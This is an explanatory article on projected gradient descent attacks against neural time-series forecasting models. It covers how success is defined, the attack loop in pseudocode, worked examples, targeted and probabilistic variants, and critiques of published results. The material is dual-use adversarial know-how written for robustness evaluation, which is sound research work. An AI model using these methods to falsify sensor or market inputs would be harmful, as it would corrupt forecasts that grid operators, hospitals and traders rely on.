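# Projected gradient descent attacks on time-series forecasting models and how to read the loss of accuracy

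## Forecasting models as regressions, and what it means to attack one

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its recorded past, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from last week's meter readings. Power companies, hospitals, financial firms and network operators rely on it, and many now use neural networks to do it. A neural network is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure fits to past data.

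An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate change to its inputs, usually a small one, that makes its output wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard method for finding such a change. It uses derivatives of the model's error to decide which inputs to raise or lower, then changes them in many small steps, bringing the total change back within a fixed limit after each step. Researchers first used PGD on image classifiers, where a failed prediction is a wrong label. A forecast is a number that is nearly always somewhat off even without an attack, so attacks on forecasting models need a different definition of failure.

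### From a window of readings to a horizon of numbers

A forecaster takes in a *lookback window*, the most recent L readings, and predicts the next H time steps, the *horizon*. Statisticians call any model that predicts real numbers from its inputs a regression. We can write the forecaster as ŷ = f_θ(x), where x is the window, ŷ the forecast and θ the weights. If the system records D quantities at every step, x is a table with L rows and D columns. Some models also take *covariates*, inputs other than the past of the series itself, such as temperature or the hour of day. The model in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) predicts a single wind farm's output for each of the next 8 hours from the last 12 hours of measured power and from wind-speed predictions for the coming hours. *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*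 (Galib and Bashyal, 2023) uses 23 past steps to predict the 24th.

One long series yields many test cases. Evaluators place a lookback window of L readings at the start of the record, compare the forecast with the H values that follow, then move everything one step along and repeat. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) gives the number of input-target pairs from a series of T readings as N = T − L − H + 1. A year of hourly data has 8,760 readings, so a lookback of 96 hours and a horizon of 24 yield 8,641 pairs. A reading from the middle of the year appears in 96 lookback windows and 24 horizons, so the test cases are far from independent, and an attack that treats each window separately can give one reading 96 different altered values.

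Before training, practitioners usually standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Wind speed in metres per second rarely passes 30, while a wind farm's output in kilowatts runs to tens of thousands, so without rescaling the larger numbers would dominate the training. Careful practitioners compute the mean and standard deviation from the training data alone, so that no information about the test period leaks into the model.

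Standardisation also sets the units of an attack. Heinrich and colleagues allowed wind speeds to change by up to 0.15 standardised units, which they equate with about 0.5 metres per second, so one standard deviation was a little over 3 metres per second. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, instead rescaled household power data by its minimum and maximum, so a change of 0.05 is a twentieth of the range in their initial data. The two numbers must be converted to the same scale before they can be compared.

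Two measures of error recur throughout the literature. Call the forecast minus the true value the *residual*. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the residuals over the horizon, and the mean squared error (MSE) averages their squares:

MAE = (1/H) Σ |ŷₕ − yₕ|  MSE = (1/H) Σ (ŷₕ − yₕ)²

Take a four-hour forecast in megawatts:

If the true values are 50, 52, 55 and 53 MW and the model forecasts 51, 50, 55 and 57 MW, the residuals (forecast minus truth) are +1, −2, 0 and +4 MW. The mean absolute error (MAE) is then (1 + 2 + 0 + 4)/4 = 1.75 MW, and the mean squared error (MSE) is (1 + 4 + 0 + 16)/4 = 5.25 MW².

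The last hour contributes 4 of the 7 units of absolute error and 16 of the 21 units of squared error. An attacker who maximises MSE therefore gains most from one or two very bad hours, while one who maximises MAE gains as much from a modest error spread over the whole day. Many papers report the square root of the MSE, the RMSE, because it is in the same units as the original data.

### The models under attack

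The simplest forecasters are linear and predict each future value as a weighted sum of the readings in the window. Larger networks are often compared against them. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), process the window one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. Convolutional networks, which also appear often in attack studies, slide short learned filters along the series. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, compare all parts of the window with one another and weight them by relevance; Informer and PatchTST are forecasting versions. State-space models carry an internal state as recurrent networks do, but update it by a largely linear rule that is fast to compute over very long windows.

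Developers train a pretrained or "foundation" forecaster as one large model on series from many fields, and users then apply it to a new series with no further training. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. The weights of these models stay frozen in deployment, so every user of a given version runs the same function.

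### Two gradients of one error

Training and attacking a forecasting model both use derivatives of the loss, a measure of the model's error. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, holding the data fixed, and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attack instead holds the weights fixed, differentiates with respect to the inputs, and adjusts them to raise the loss. Su and colleagues write training as a minimisation over the weights θ and the attack as a maximisation over the perturbation δ, the change the attacker adds to the input window, with a limit on the size of δ.

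A linear model with two inputs shows how the gradient used in training differs from the one used in an attack. Let ŷ = 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂, with readings x₁ = 40 and x₂ = 50. The forecast is 52, so if the true value is 50, the residual is 2 and the squared error is 4. The derivative with respect to each weight is twice the residual times the matching *input*, which gives 160 and 200. The derivative with respect to each input is twice the residual times the matching *weight*, which gives 1.2 and 3.2. An attacker can see from the second pair that the latest reading, x₂, has the larger effect and that raising it increases the error. Raising it from 50 to 51 moves the forecast to 52.8 and the squared error from 4 to 7.84. That is a rise of 3.84, more than the 3.2 expected from the gradient, because the error curve bends. This gap is one reason to take several small steps instead of one large one.

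In a linear model, the weights give the forecast's sensitivity to each reading, which is the same for every input window. In a neural network, the sensitivity varies from window to window, so the attacker has to compute it for each one. This sensitivity is the gradient of the forecast with respect to the input, and the software used to train networks can compute it by backpropagation with little extra work.

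### What the attacker knows, and when the attack happens

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and computes its gradients directly. In a query attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the forecasts, and infers which changes make them worse. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses white-box methods to compute a perturbation on a substitute model, then applies it to the real model's input. Many papers call both query and transfer attacks "black-box", so readers can't tell from the term which was used. PGD is a white-box method, but it can supply the perturbation for a transfer attack.

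An attack's success depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, ran five attacks on three networks that predict a car's steering angle, a regression task like forecasting. With full knowledge of the model, four of the attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average. In the black-box setting, the average fell to 4%. Keeping the weights secret protected those models considerably, but several pretrained forecasters have public weights, and an attacker who knows that a company runs one of them can compute exact gradients on their own computer.

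*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker for electricity-demand forecasting, one who controls some smart meters and can query the forecaster but has no access to its parameters, gradients or training data.

These attacks happen at forecast time, when the model is already trained and the attacker alters its inputs. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues specify that their attacker can choose when to alter incoming readings but cannot change the training data or the model's parameters. *Poisoning* alters the training data and so changes the weights the model learns, which means a poisoned model can make errors on clean inputs too. One intrusion can do both if, for example, a utility retrains every month on its own meter records, because the model then learns from the altered readings.

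### When an attack on a forecast has succeeded

An attack on a time-series classifier succeeds if it changes the label while keeping the altered series within a distance ε of the original, following the definition of an adversarial example in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019). A forecast has no label to change. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) points out that in regression, any change in the input should be expected to produce some change in the output. A demand forecast that moves from 812 to 813 MW after a meter reading rises is working correctly. As a result, "there is no natural margin in regression tasks," as *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) puts it.

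Even for classifiers, the term "adversarial example" has never had a settled definition. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) noted the lack of a standard one. He preferred to define it as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the mistake follows, and to judge mistakes against a standard of correct behaviour. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) separates two tests that writers often conflate, whether the prediction changed and whether the prediction on the altered input is wrong. Both tests have counterparts in regression, where they are much more likely to give different answers.

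The *minimum-deviation* definition compares the attacked forecast with the clean one. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, use it for steering models: an attack succeeds if the output moves by at least a chosen amount. With τ for that amount, the condition is

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≥ τ.

Under the *error-threshold* definition, success means that the error against the truth y passes from acceptable to unacceptable. With κ for the largest acceptable error,

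|f(x) − y| ≤ κ and |f(x + δ) − y| > κ.

This second condition assumes that the perturbation does not change the true future, which holds for a falsified meter reading but not for every kind of perturbation. Suppose the true demand is 100 MW and both τ and κ are 5 MW.

| Clean forecast | Attacked forecast | Deviation | Error before and after | Minimum deviation met? | Error threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
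| 101 | 109 | 8 | 1, then 9 | yes | yes |
| 104 | 98 | 6 | 4, then 2 | yes | no |
| 104 | 106 | 2 | 4, then 6 | no | yes |
| 108 | 115 | 7 | 8, then 15 | yes | no |

In the row that ends at 98, the attack counts as a success under minimum deviation even though it improved the forecast. In the row that starts at 108, the attack can't count as a success under the error threshold, however much worse it makes the forecast, because the clean error was already above κ. The row from 104 to 106 shows that a small deviation can be enough when the clean error is already close to κ. The attacked error can never exceed the clean error plus the deviation, so an attack needs a deviation greater than κ minus the clean error to cross κ.

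Minimum deviation is practical because anyone can compute it as soon as the forecast comes out, while the true values are known only after the horizon has passed. The error threshold is closer to a measure of harm. Shi and colleagues describe their attacker's aim in similar terms, as forecasts that deviate far enough to leave "operational tolerance bands". When the horizon has several steps, both definitions must also specify whether the threshold applies to the average or to the worst step. A 24-hour forecast that is perfect for 23 hours and 24 MW out in the last has an MAE of only 1 MW, so it can count as accurate under a threshold on the average error but not under the same threshold on the worst hour.

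When an attack does moderate damage, the choice of error threshold can decide whether it counts as a success. Under an untargeted PGD attack, the average RMSE of Heinrich and colleagues' wind-farm model rose from 12.90% to 15.30% of installed capacity. The attack succeeded if the operator can tolerate an average of up to 15%, but failed if the limit is 16%. Individual farms can exceed a limit that the average meets. The attacked errors had a standard deviation of 1.29 points across the ten farms, so several farms very probably exceeded 16%. The error of their second model, a convolutional network that forecast wind power for the whole of Germany from weather maps, rose from 5.24% to 46.18%, so the attack succeeded under any limit between 6% and 46%.

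Research on steering models shows how people choose these limits. *DeepBillboard* (2018), which tested driving models against manipulated roadside billboards, counted the share of camera frames whose steering error exceeded a preset limit, and left that limit to existing safety standards. Deng and colleagues set theirs at 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, because a deviation of that size can carry a car well off course and because the success rates of all five attacks began to fall at that point. A grid operator could give a reason like the first, which concerns the consequences of an error, but the second describes how the attacks perform rather than what is safe.

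Most forecasting studies avoid the problem by reporting how much the average error rose and leaving the reader to judge whether the rise matters. This is more informative than a success rate, but Zhang and colleagues warn that when the clean error was tiny, the error can still be acceptable after a large relative rise. The workable definition for forecasting therefore keeps Goodfellow's criterion of intent and adds a limit on the change. An adversarial example is a lookback window, together with any covariates, that someone has altered within a stated budget to make the forecast worse. This definition leaves open how much worse the forecast gets and whether that is too much.

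### From image classifiers to forecasters

The methods came from image recognition. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that small, deliberate changes to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. Goodfellow and colleagues followed with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every input by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Kurakin and colleagues repeated this in smaller steps, which is known as the basic iterative method. Madry and colleagues then added a random starting point and called the result PGD. They also used it to train image classifiers that resist attack. However, Nguyen and Raff, like Heinrich and colleagues, use "PGD" for a version that starts from the unaltered input, which others would call the basic iterative method.

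Attacks on regression models came later. In 2018, Nguyen and Raff ran FGSM and a ten-step PGD against networks that predicted quantities such as house prices from tabular data. Su and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Mode and Hoque among the early attacks on neural forecasters. It applied FGSM and the basic iterative method to convolutional, LSTM and GRU models, replacing the image with a time series and the classification loss with mean squared error. Heinrich and colleagues applied PGD to wind power forecasts in 2023, after others had attacked load and solar forecasts.

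Since then, researchers have mostly stopped treating a time series as a one-dimensional image. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) examines whether an attacker can corrupt the forecast of one series by altering only other, correlated series, a question with no obvious equivalent for a single photograph. *Fre-CW* (2025) adapts Carlini and Wagner's strong attack on classifiers to steer a whole forecast towards a chosen sequence, and uses PGD's projection to keep the change small. Su and colleagues require each time step to have the same altered value in every overlapping window that contains it. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attack fewer than 10% of the time steps in a live data stream and report rises in error of up to 2.42 times, though they measure the error only at the attacked steps.

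Work on pretrained forecasters has moved towards attacks that don't use the model's gradients, and Shi and colleagues evaluate their defence against attacks of this kind. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), also on energy forecasting, still describes attacks on forecasting models as less explored than attacks on classifiers. PGD is still used for white-box tests. Zhang and colleagues used it for the white-box part of their study of the six pretrained models, and used query methods for the rest.

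## How the attack is built: loss, gradient step and projection

PGD searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss L the most while staying within a budget ε:

max L(f(x + δ), ref) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ref is the *reference forecast*, the sequence that the attack pushes the forecast away from. Most papers use the true future values. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets each input change by up to 0.1, regardless of the others. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so all the inputs share one budget. Su and colleagues describe ℓ∞ as the most common choice.

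No practical formula gives the best δ for a large neural network, so PGD searches for it in small steps meant to increase the loss. It ends with one perturbation and the error it causes. The model's worst error within the budget is at least that large and may be larger, which is why the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes gradient search as giving a lower bound.

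### The loop, step by step

The pseudocode below is for an ℓ∞ budget. The direction s is +1 when the attack pushes the forecast away from the reference and −1 when it pulls the forecast towards it.

```
given:  forecaster f with fixed weights, window x, reference ref,
        direction s, budget ε, step size α, number of steps K

best_δ     ← 0
best_score ← s · L(f(x), ref)
δ          ← random values between −ε and +ε

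for k = 0, 1, ..., K:
    ŷ     ← f(x + δ)                    forward pass
    score ← s · L(ŷ, ref)               loss
    if score > best_score:              keep the best iterate
        best_δ, best_score ← δ, score
    if k = K: stop
    g ← gradient of score with respect to δ
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)                 signed step
    δ ← clip(δ, −ε, +ε)                 projection

return best_δ
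```

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, 0 or −1, so every input with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α, however weakly it affects the forecast. This suits an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each input separately, so changing an unimportant reading by the full amount doesn't reduce how much the important ones can change.

Projection returns δ to the nearest point inside the budget. Under ℓ∞, this means clipping each entry separately. When ε is 0.1, an entry of 0.12 becomes 0.10, and entries already within ±0.1 stay the same. Under ℓ2, if the length of δ exceeds ε, the attacker multiplies every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂. Lecture slides from Tulane University recommend this rescaling for every norm other than ℓ∞, but it finds the nearest allowed point only for ℓ2. The gradient step also depends on the norm. An ℓ2 attack moves along g/‖g‖₂, the gradient divided by its length, because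 all entries share one budget and the inputs that affect the loss most should change most.

Some forecasting papers omit the sign and add α times the raw gradient, even under an ℓ∞ budget. *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting* (Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues, 2023) and *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* both write PGD this way. The steps still increase the loss, but inputs with small gradients need many more of them to reach the limit of the budget.

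The loop keeps the best iterate because a fixed step can carry δ past a peak in the loss, leaving the last iterate worse than an earlier one. Govindarajulu and colleagues use a version of Auto-PGD, a variant that adjusts its step size. Their version stores the best input so far and returns to it each time it halves the step. In the pseudocode, the unaltered window is the first candidate, so the returned score is never worse than the score with no attack.

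PGD's random start can weaken the attack. Su and colleagues ran PGD and the basic iterative method, which starts from the unaltered window, with ten steps of ε/10 on ETT, a public set of readings from electricity transformers. The basic iterative method raised the squared error of four models by 6.3% on average, and PGD raised it by 4.6%. Ten steps of that size move an input by at most ε, but an input that starts at the wrong end of its range must move 2ε to reach the other end.

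### One attack by hand

Take a linear forecaster that predicts a single value from three readings, all in standardised units. Its weights are (0.6, 0.3, −0.1), the readings are (1.0, 0.5, 2.0), and the true value turns out to be 0.05. The forecast is

0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.55,

so the residual is 0.50 and the squared error 0.25. The input gradient, twice the residual times each weight, is (0.6, 0.3, −0.1) here because twice the residual happens to be 1. The signs are (+, +, −): raise the first two readings and lower the third.

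With a budget of 0.1, a step size of 0.04 and a start at δ = 0, the loop runs as follows.

| Step | δ after projection | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.55 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | (0.04, 0.04, −0.04) | 0.59 | 0.2916 |
| 2 | (0.08, 0.08, −0.08) | 0.63 | 0.3364 |
| 3 | (0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | 0.65 | 0.3600 |
| 4 | (0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | 0.65 | 0.3600 |

The third step would have taken each entry to 0.12, but clipping brought it back to 0.10. Clipping limits every later step in the same way. The squared error under attack is 44% higher than the clean error, although no reading moved by more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

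An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 has a smaller effect. The best perturbation is proportional to the weights, about (0.088, 0.044, −0.015). It raises the forecast to 0.618 and the squared error by 29%, to 0.322. A perturbation in the signed direction (+, +, −) with the same length would move the forecast by 0.058 instead of 0.068, so the step has to match the norm.

### Why a linear model needs only one step

The example follows a general rule. For a linear forecaster with weights w and clean residual r, the residual after the attack is

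r + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Each term wᵢδᵢ can be at most ε|wᵢ| in size, and it reaches that value when δᵢ is +ε or −ε. The attacker chooses the signs so that every term pushes in the direction in which the residual already points. Hence

worst absolute error = |r| + ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

In the example this is 0.50 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.60, and its square is 0.36. MIT lecture notes derive the same shift, ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and explain that it can become large when a model has many inputs.

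FGSM reaches this optimum in its single step of size ε because the gradient signs are the same everywhere in the budget. Anyone who writes attack code can test it on a linear model, where PGD must reproduce the value that the formula gives.

The formula also shows why random noise is a weak attack. If each input moves by +ε or −ε at random, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For 96 equal weights, this is about a tenth of the worst case. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) tested attacks on models that estimate drowsiness or reaction time from brain signals, including a linear ridge regression. The attacks raised the output by the intended 0.2 in nearly every case, while random noise of about the same overall size never did.

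Iteration can find a larger error than a single step when the gradient changes sign within the budget ε. Suppose a demand forecast falls slightly as the temperature rises, with a slope of −0.2, until air conditioning starts and the slope becomes +2.8. The current reading is 0.02 below that threshold, ε is 0.1, and the forecast is already too high, so the attack tries to raise it. Lowering the temperature by 0.1 raises the forecast by 0.02, while increasing it by 0.1 crosses the threshold and raises the forecast by 0.22. FGSM lowers the temperature because it follows the local gradient. An iterative attack that starts from the unaltered reading does the same, because the slope is the same at every step down. A uniform random start lands above the threshold 40% of the time, and from there the gradient leads to the larger error. Iteration without a random start helps when the error peaks inside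 the budget and a single full step would overshoot the peak.

Real forecasters can be close to linear over small changes. On electricity consumption data with a budget of 10% of each reading, Su and colleagues found that FGSM and the ten-step basic iterative method both raised the squared error of a model called FreTS by 8.8%. On two other models the methods differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, and on a Transformer the iterative attack raised the error by 5.8%, against 8.7% for FGSM. The comparison isn't clean, because each reading appears in several overlapping windows and the researchers kept only one of its altered values, chosen at random. This may have reduced any advantage from iterating.

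### Fixed weights and moving scales

The evaluator keeps the model's weights fixed during the attack, because changing them would mean measuring the error of a different model. The evaluator also switches the model to inference mode, because some networks drop random connections during training and their forecasts would otherwise vary randomly from step to step.

The gradient has to pass through everything between the altered reading and the final forecast, including any rescaling inside the model. Many recent forecasters use reversible instance normalisation (ReVIN), a layer that subtracts the window's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and undoes both operations on the output. Zhang and colleagues list it for four of their six pretrained models. With ReVIN, each reading affects the forecast both through the network and through the mean and standard deviation that the layer restores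 at the end.

A version that subtracts only the mean m shows what goes wrong when the attacker ignores the route through the scaling layer. Let the forecast from three readings be

ŷ = m + 0.5(x₁ − m) + 0.2(x₂ − m) − 0.1(x₃ − m).

The inner weights sum to 0.6, so the forecast also includes 0.4 of the mean. Each reading makes up a third of the mean, which adds about 0.133 to its inner weight and gives sensitivities of 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033. The third is positive although its inner weight is negative. Code that treats m as a constant would therefore lower x₃ and move the forecast by 0.093 instead of the possible 0.100. The difference is small here because x₃ matters little, but in a long window the same mistake can give many inputs the wrong gradient sign. The mistake doesn't show up in training, because the mean doesn't depend on the weights and the training gradients are still correct.

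In a model with ReVIN, raising every reading by ε raises the mean by ε and leaves the normalised window unchanged, so the forecast rises by exactly ε at every step of the horizon. An attack can therefore shift the forecast of any such model by at least ε, whatever the model has learned. That shift of ε is correct behaviour, since a forecast should rise when the whole series does.

Some models break the chain of derivatives. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins before processing them, so a tiny change that leaves a value in the same bin doesn't affect the output. Zhang and colleagues therefore didn't run PGD on these two models. Their query attacks still raised the models' errors on a dataset of US births, on average by 1.11 and 2.50 times the clean error.

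### What to push the forecast away from

Most untargeted attacks maximise the error against the true future value, which assumes the attacker knows tomorrow's demand when falsifying today's readings. That assumption is acceptable for an evaluator who wants the worst case, but it is a strong one for a claim about what an intruder could do. In the linear example, the attacker needs the true value only to learn the sign of the residual, which determines whether the attack raises or lowers the forecast.

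Zhang and colleagues use the clean forecast as the reference instead, on the ground that the truth is unavailable at forecast time. Then the attack tries to move the forecast as far as possible from where it was. This creates a technical problem at the start. The gradient of the squared error is

2 × (f(x + δ) − f(x)) × (gradient of f),

and at δ = 0 the bracket is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the step is zero, and the loop returns the unaltered window however many iterations it runs. FGSM fails in the same way, since its only step starts from δ = 0. Mean absolute error doesn't help: its derivative is undefined at a perfect match, and software normally returns zero there.

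Starting from a random offset solves this. If the worked example starts at δ = (0.02, −0.05, 0.03), the forecast drops from its clean value of 0.550 to 0.544, and the gradient steps then lower it further. The attack ends at δ = (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1) with a forecast of 0.45. The update rule that Zhang and colleagues print would not move from δ = 0, so their code presumably started from a different point.

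The attacked forecast of 0.45 is closer to the true value of 0.05 than the clean forecast was, so the attack reduced the squared error by 36%, from 0.25 to 0.16. Other random starts raise the forecast to 0.65, which gives a squared error of 0.36. The two directions are equally likely, so the average squared error is 0.26, only 4% above the clean error.

With d for the shift the attack can cause, ε times the sum of the absolute weights, the general result is:

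- knowing the sign of the residual: squared error = r² + 2|r|d + d²
- guessing it at random: average squared error = r² + d²

The middle term accounts for most of the added error when d is small compared with r, but an attacker who guesses the direction gains nothing from it on average. Such an attacker does even worse under mean absolute error. When the clean residual is larger than d, one direction adds d and the other subtracts d, so the average rise is zero. An attacker without the truth can do serious harm only where the shift is large relative to the forecaster's ordinary error, so the most accurate forecasts are the most exposed.

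An attacker might also try to predict the sign. If the guess is right with probability p, the average squared error is r² + d² + 2(2p − 1)|r|d. At p = 0.6 this gives 0.28 in the example, a rise of 12%. Su and colleagues tested a method of this kind by Jiao and colleagues. One classifier selects the windows worth attacking, another predicts the direction, and FGSM then raises or lowers the forecast. On the ETT data the method increased the squared error by 0.8% on average, against 6.1% for FGSM using the true values. Part of the gap comes from the windows the method doesn't attack, but the figures are consistent with the sign being hard to predict.

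### Pulling the forecast towards a target

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the sequence the model should produce, and the loop minimises the distance to it. Only the direction s in the pseudocode changes, from +1 to −1. The attacker doesn't need to know the true future values. For example, someone who profits when a utility buys too much power wants a high forecast, whatever tomorrow's demand turns out to be. The gradient is also no longer zero at the start, because the clean forecast already differs from the target.

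Meng and colleagues use a loss that fits this aim closely. For a desired rise of t, they minimise

max(f(x) + t − f(x + δ), 0).

At the start, this loss equals t and its gradient is the negative of the forecast's gradient, so the first step raises the forecast. Once the forecast has risen by t, the loss is zero and the attack stops.

Zhang and colleagues build their targets by multiplying the clean forecast by a number a and adding a term that can vary over time. Govindarajulu and colleagues add targets that cap the forecast's height and targets that apply only inside a chosen time window. The table shows these targets for a four-hour clean forecast of (0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3).

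| Pattern | Rule | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | multiply by 2 | 0.8, 1.2, 1.0, 0.6 |
| Flipping | multiply by −1 | −0.4, −0.6, −0.5, −0.3 |
| Drift | add 0.1 × hour | 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 |
| Local offset | subtract 0.3 in hour 2 only | 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Cap | limit to 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 |

Flipping the sign turns a peak into a trough only in standardised units, where zero is the series average. In raw megawatts, the same rule would produce a negative demand target.

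When the attacker has a nearby target, iteration matters even if the model is linear. Suppose the attacker in the worked example wants a forecast of 0.60. FGSM moves it from 0.55 to 0.65, which is as far from the target as before. PGD with steps of 0.04 reaches 0.59, overshoots to 0.63, then turns back because the gradient reverses once the forecast has crossed the target. The attack should return the iterate at 0.59. Govindarajulu and colleagues saw FGSM overshoot in an LSTM that forecasts Google's share price. They tried to cap the forecast over a 50-day window. PGD and Auto-PGD did so, but FGSM pushed it well down.

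*Fre-CW* compares PGD with FGSM on DLinear, a linear forecaster with 96 outputs. Both attacks pushed the forecast toward a target, which was the true future raised by a tenth of its size, so they still relied on knowing the future. PGD ended closer to the target than FGSM on all six datasets by mean absolute error, and on five by mean squared error. On the hourly ETTh1 data, for example, the mean squared error relative to the target was 0.279 with PGD and 0.308 with FGSM.

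Zhang and colleagues score a targeted attack by the share of the gap to the target that it closes. A score of 1 is a perfect hit, 0 is no effect, and a negative score means the attack moved the forecast further from the target. Against TimesFM, averaged over several budgets, PGD closed 58% of the gap for flipping, 70% for halving and 78% for a mild drift. It closed only 29% for an offset confined to the last quarter of the horizon, and the same offset scored −6.16 against UniTS.

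The score of −6.16 is probably the result of the attack returning its last iterate instead of its best one. An attack that keeps its best iterate can fall back on δ = 0, which scores zero. A mismatch between the loss that the attack minimises and the error used for scoring could make the score slightly negative, but hardly by that much. The researchers suggest that models smooth over local changes, which makes a single segment hard to move without disturbing the rest. This may be true, but it can't explain the score on its own, and the low scores probably also reflect how the attack searches.

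Targeted attacks can also be built without PGD. *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) treats the attack as a control problem in which the attacker steers a system over time so that successive forecasts follow a chosen path, while minimizing a cost function. For linear models, the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory, gives the optimal attack directly.

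### One perturbation for many hours

A model that forecasts each of the next 24 hours has 24 residuals, and a single perturbation δ affects all of them. A δ that makes the 9 a.m. forecast worse may improve the 6 p.m. forecast. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the hourly forecasts, and the choice of loss sets the weights. MSE weights each hour in proportion to its residual, while MAE uses only the residual's sign.

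The worked example can be extended to two hours. The first keeps the weights (0.6, 0.3, −0.1) and the residual +0.5. The second has weights (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) and a residual of −0.1, so the attacker wants to push the first forecast up and the second down. The gradient signs are (+, +, −) under MSE and (+, −, −) under MAE.

| Attack | Residuals | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50, −0.10 | 0.130 | 0.300 |
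| Maximise MSE | +0.60, −0.03 | 0.180 | 0.315 |
| Maximise MAE | +0.54, −0.13 | 0.154 | 0.335 |

The MSE attack increases the first hour's error as much as possible, even though this makes the second hour's forecast more accurate than before. The MAE attack makes both forecasts slightly less accurate. If the attacker could use a separate perturbation for each hour, the absolute errors would reach 0.60 and 0.21, an MAE of 0.405. Adding up the worst cases of the individual hours therefore overstates the error that one falsified window can cause.

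A single step is also no longer guaranteed to be optimal here. Under MSE, each hour's weight in the gradient changes with its residual, so the gradient signs can switch within the budget even though every output is linear.

Su and colleagues found that attacking with a given loss raised that error measure slightly more than attacking with the other loss did. They compared FGSM, which uses MSE, with a version by Wu and colleagues that uses MAE. On the electricity data, the MSE version raised the average MSE by 8.0% and the MAE by 6.3%, while the MAE version raised them by 7.7% and 7.0%. An evaluator who reports MAE should therefore attack with MAE, because an MSE attack will understate how much the same budget can raise it.

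### Forecasters that output a distribution

Many forecasters predict a probability distribution instead of one number per hour, so the attacker must choose a statistic of that distribution to attack, such as its mean or the probability that demand exceeds a limit. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this for recurrent networks that forecast one step at a time. At each step, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, draws a random value from that distribution, and feeds it back in as the next input. After a few steps, the joint distribution has no simple formula, so the software estimates any statistic by averaging over many runs of the model, and the attacker needs the gradient of that average.

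The *score-function* estimator gets this gradient without differentiating the sampled values. It draws samples, and multiplies each one's statistic by the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to that sample. The average is correct but very noisy. The *reparametrisation* estimator writes each sampled value as

y = μ + σ × η,

where η is random noise drawn from a standard normal distribution that doesn't depend on the inputs. With the noise held fixed, y is an ordinary differentiable function of the inputs, and backpropagation handles the rest.

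For a single forecast step, the score-function gradient estimate is much noisier than the reparametrised one. Suppose μ = 0.55, as in the worked example, σ is constant at 0.2, and the attacker targets the mean. Under reparametrisation, every sample gives exactly the right gradient, the weights (0.6, 0.3, −0.1). The score-function estimate is those weights times a random factor that averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 3.1. With one sample, the factor is negative almost half the time, which reverses the sign of every component of the gradient. Reducing the typical error to 10% takes nearly a thousand samples.

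In the experiments of Dang-Nhu and colleagues, reparametrisation gave clearly stronger attacks than the score function. For trading decisions on S&P 500 stocks, it succeeded in 16% more cases at the same budget. For hourly electricity consumption, the attack tried to move the forecast for the 18th hour to 50% above or below its clean value. At a budget of 1.0, it lowered that forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the test samples. The method is slow, taking about three hours on one graphics card for a batch of 256 electricity sequences. It also needs a distribution that can be written in terms of fixed noise, which is easy for a normal distribution but not for a mixture of several distributions.

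In their best-known result, tiny changes to past prices, such as 0.16% on each of 100 days, made a trading strategy lose money. The targets were the true future returns, reversed around their average, so that the model would buy stocks that were about to do badly. Someone manipulating past prices would not know those returns, so the result measures the strategy's worst case and is weak evidence of what a trader could earn from the attack.

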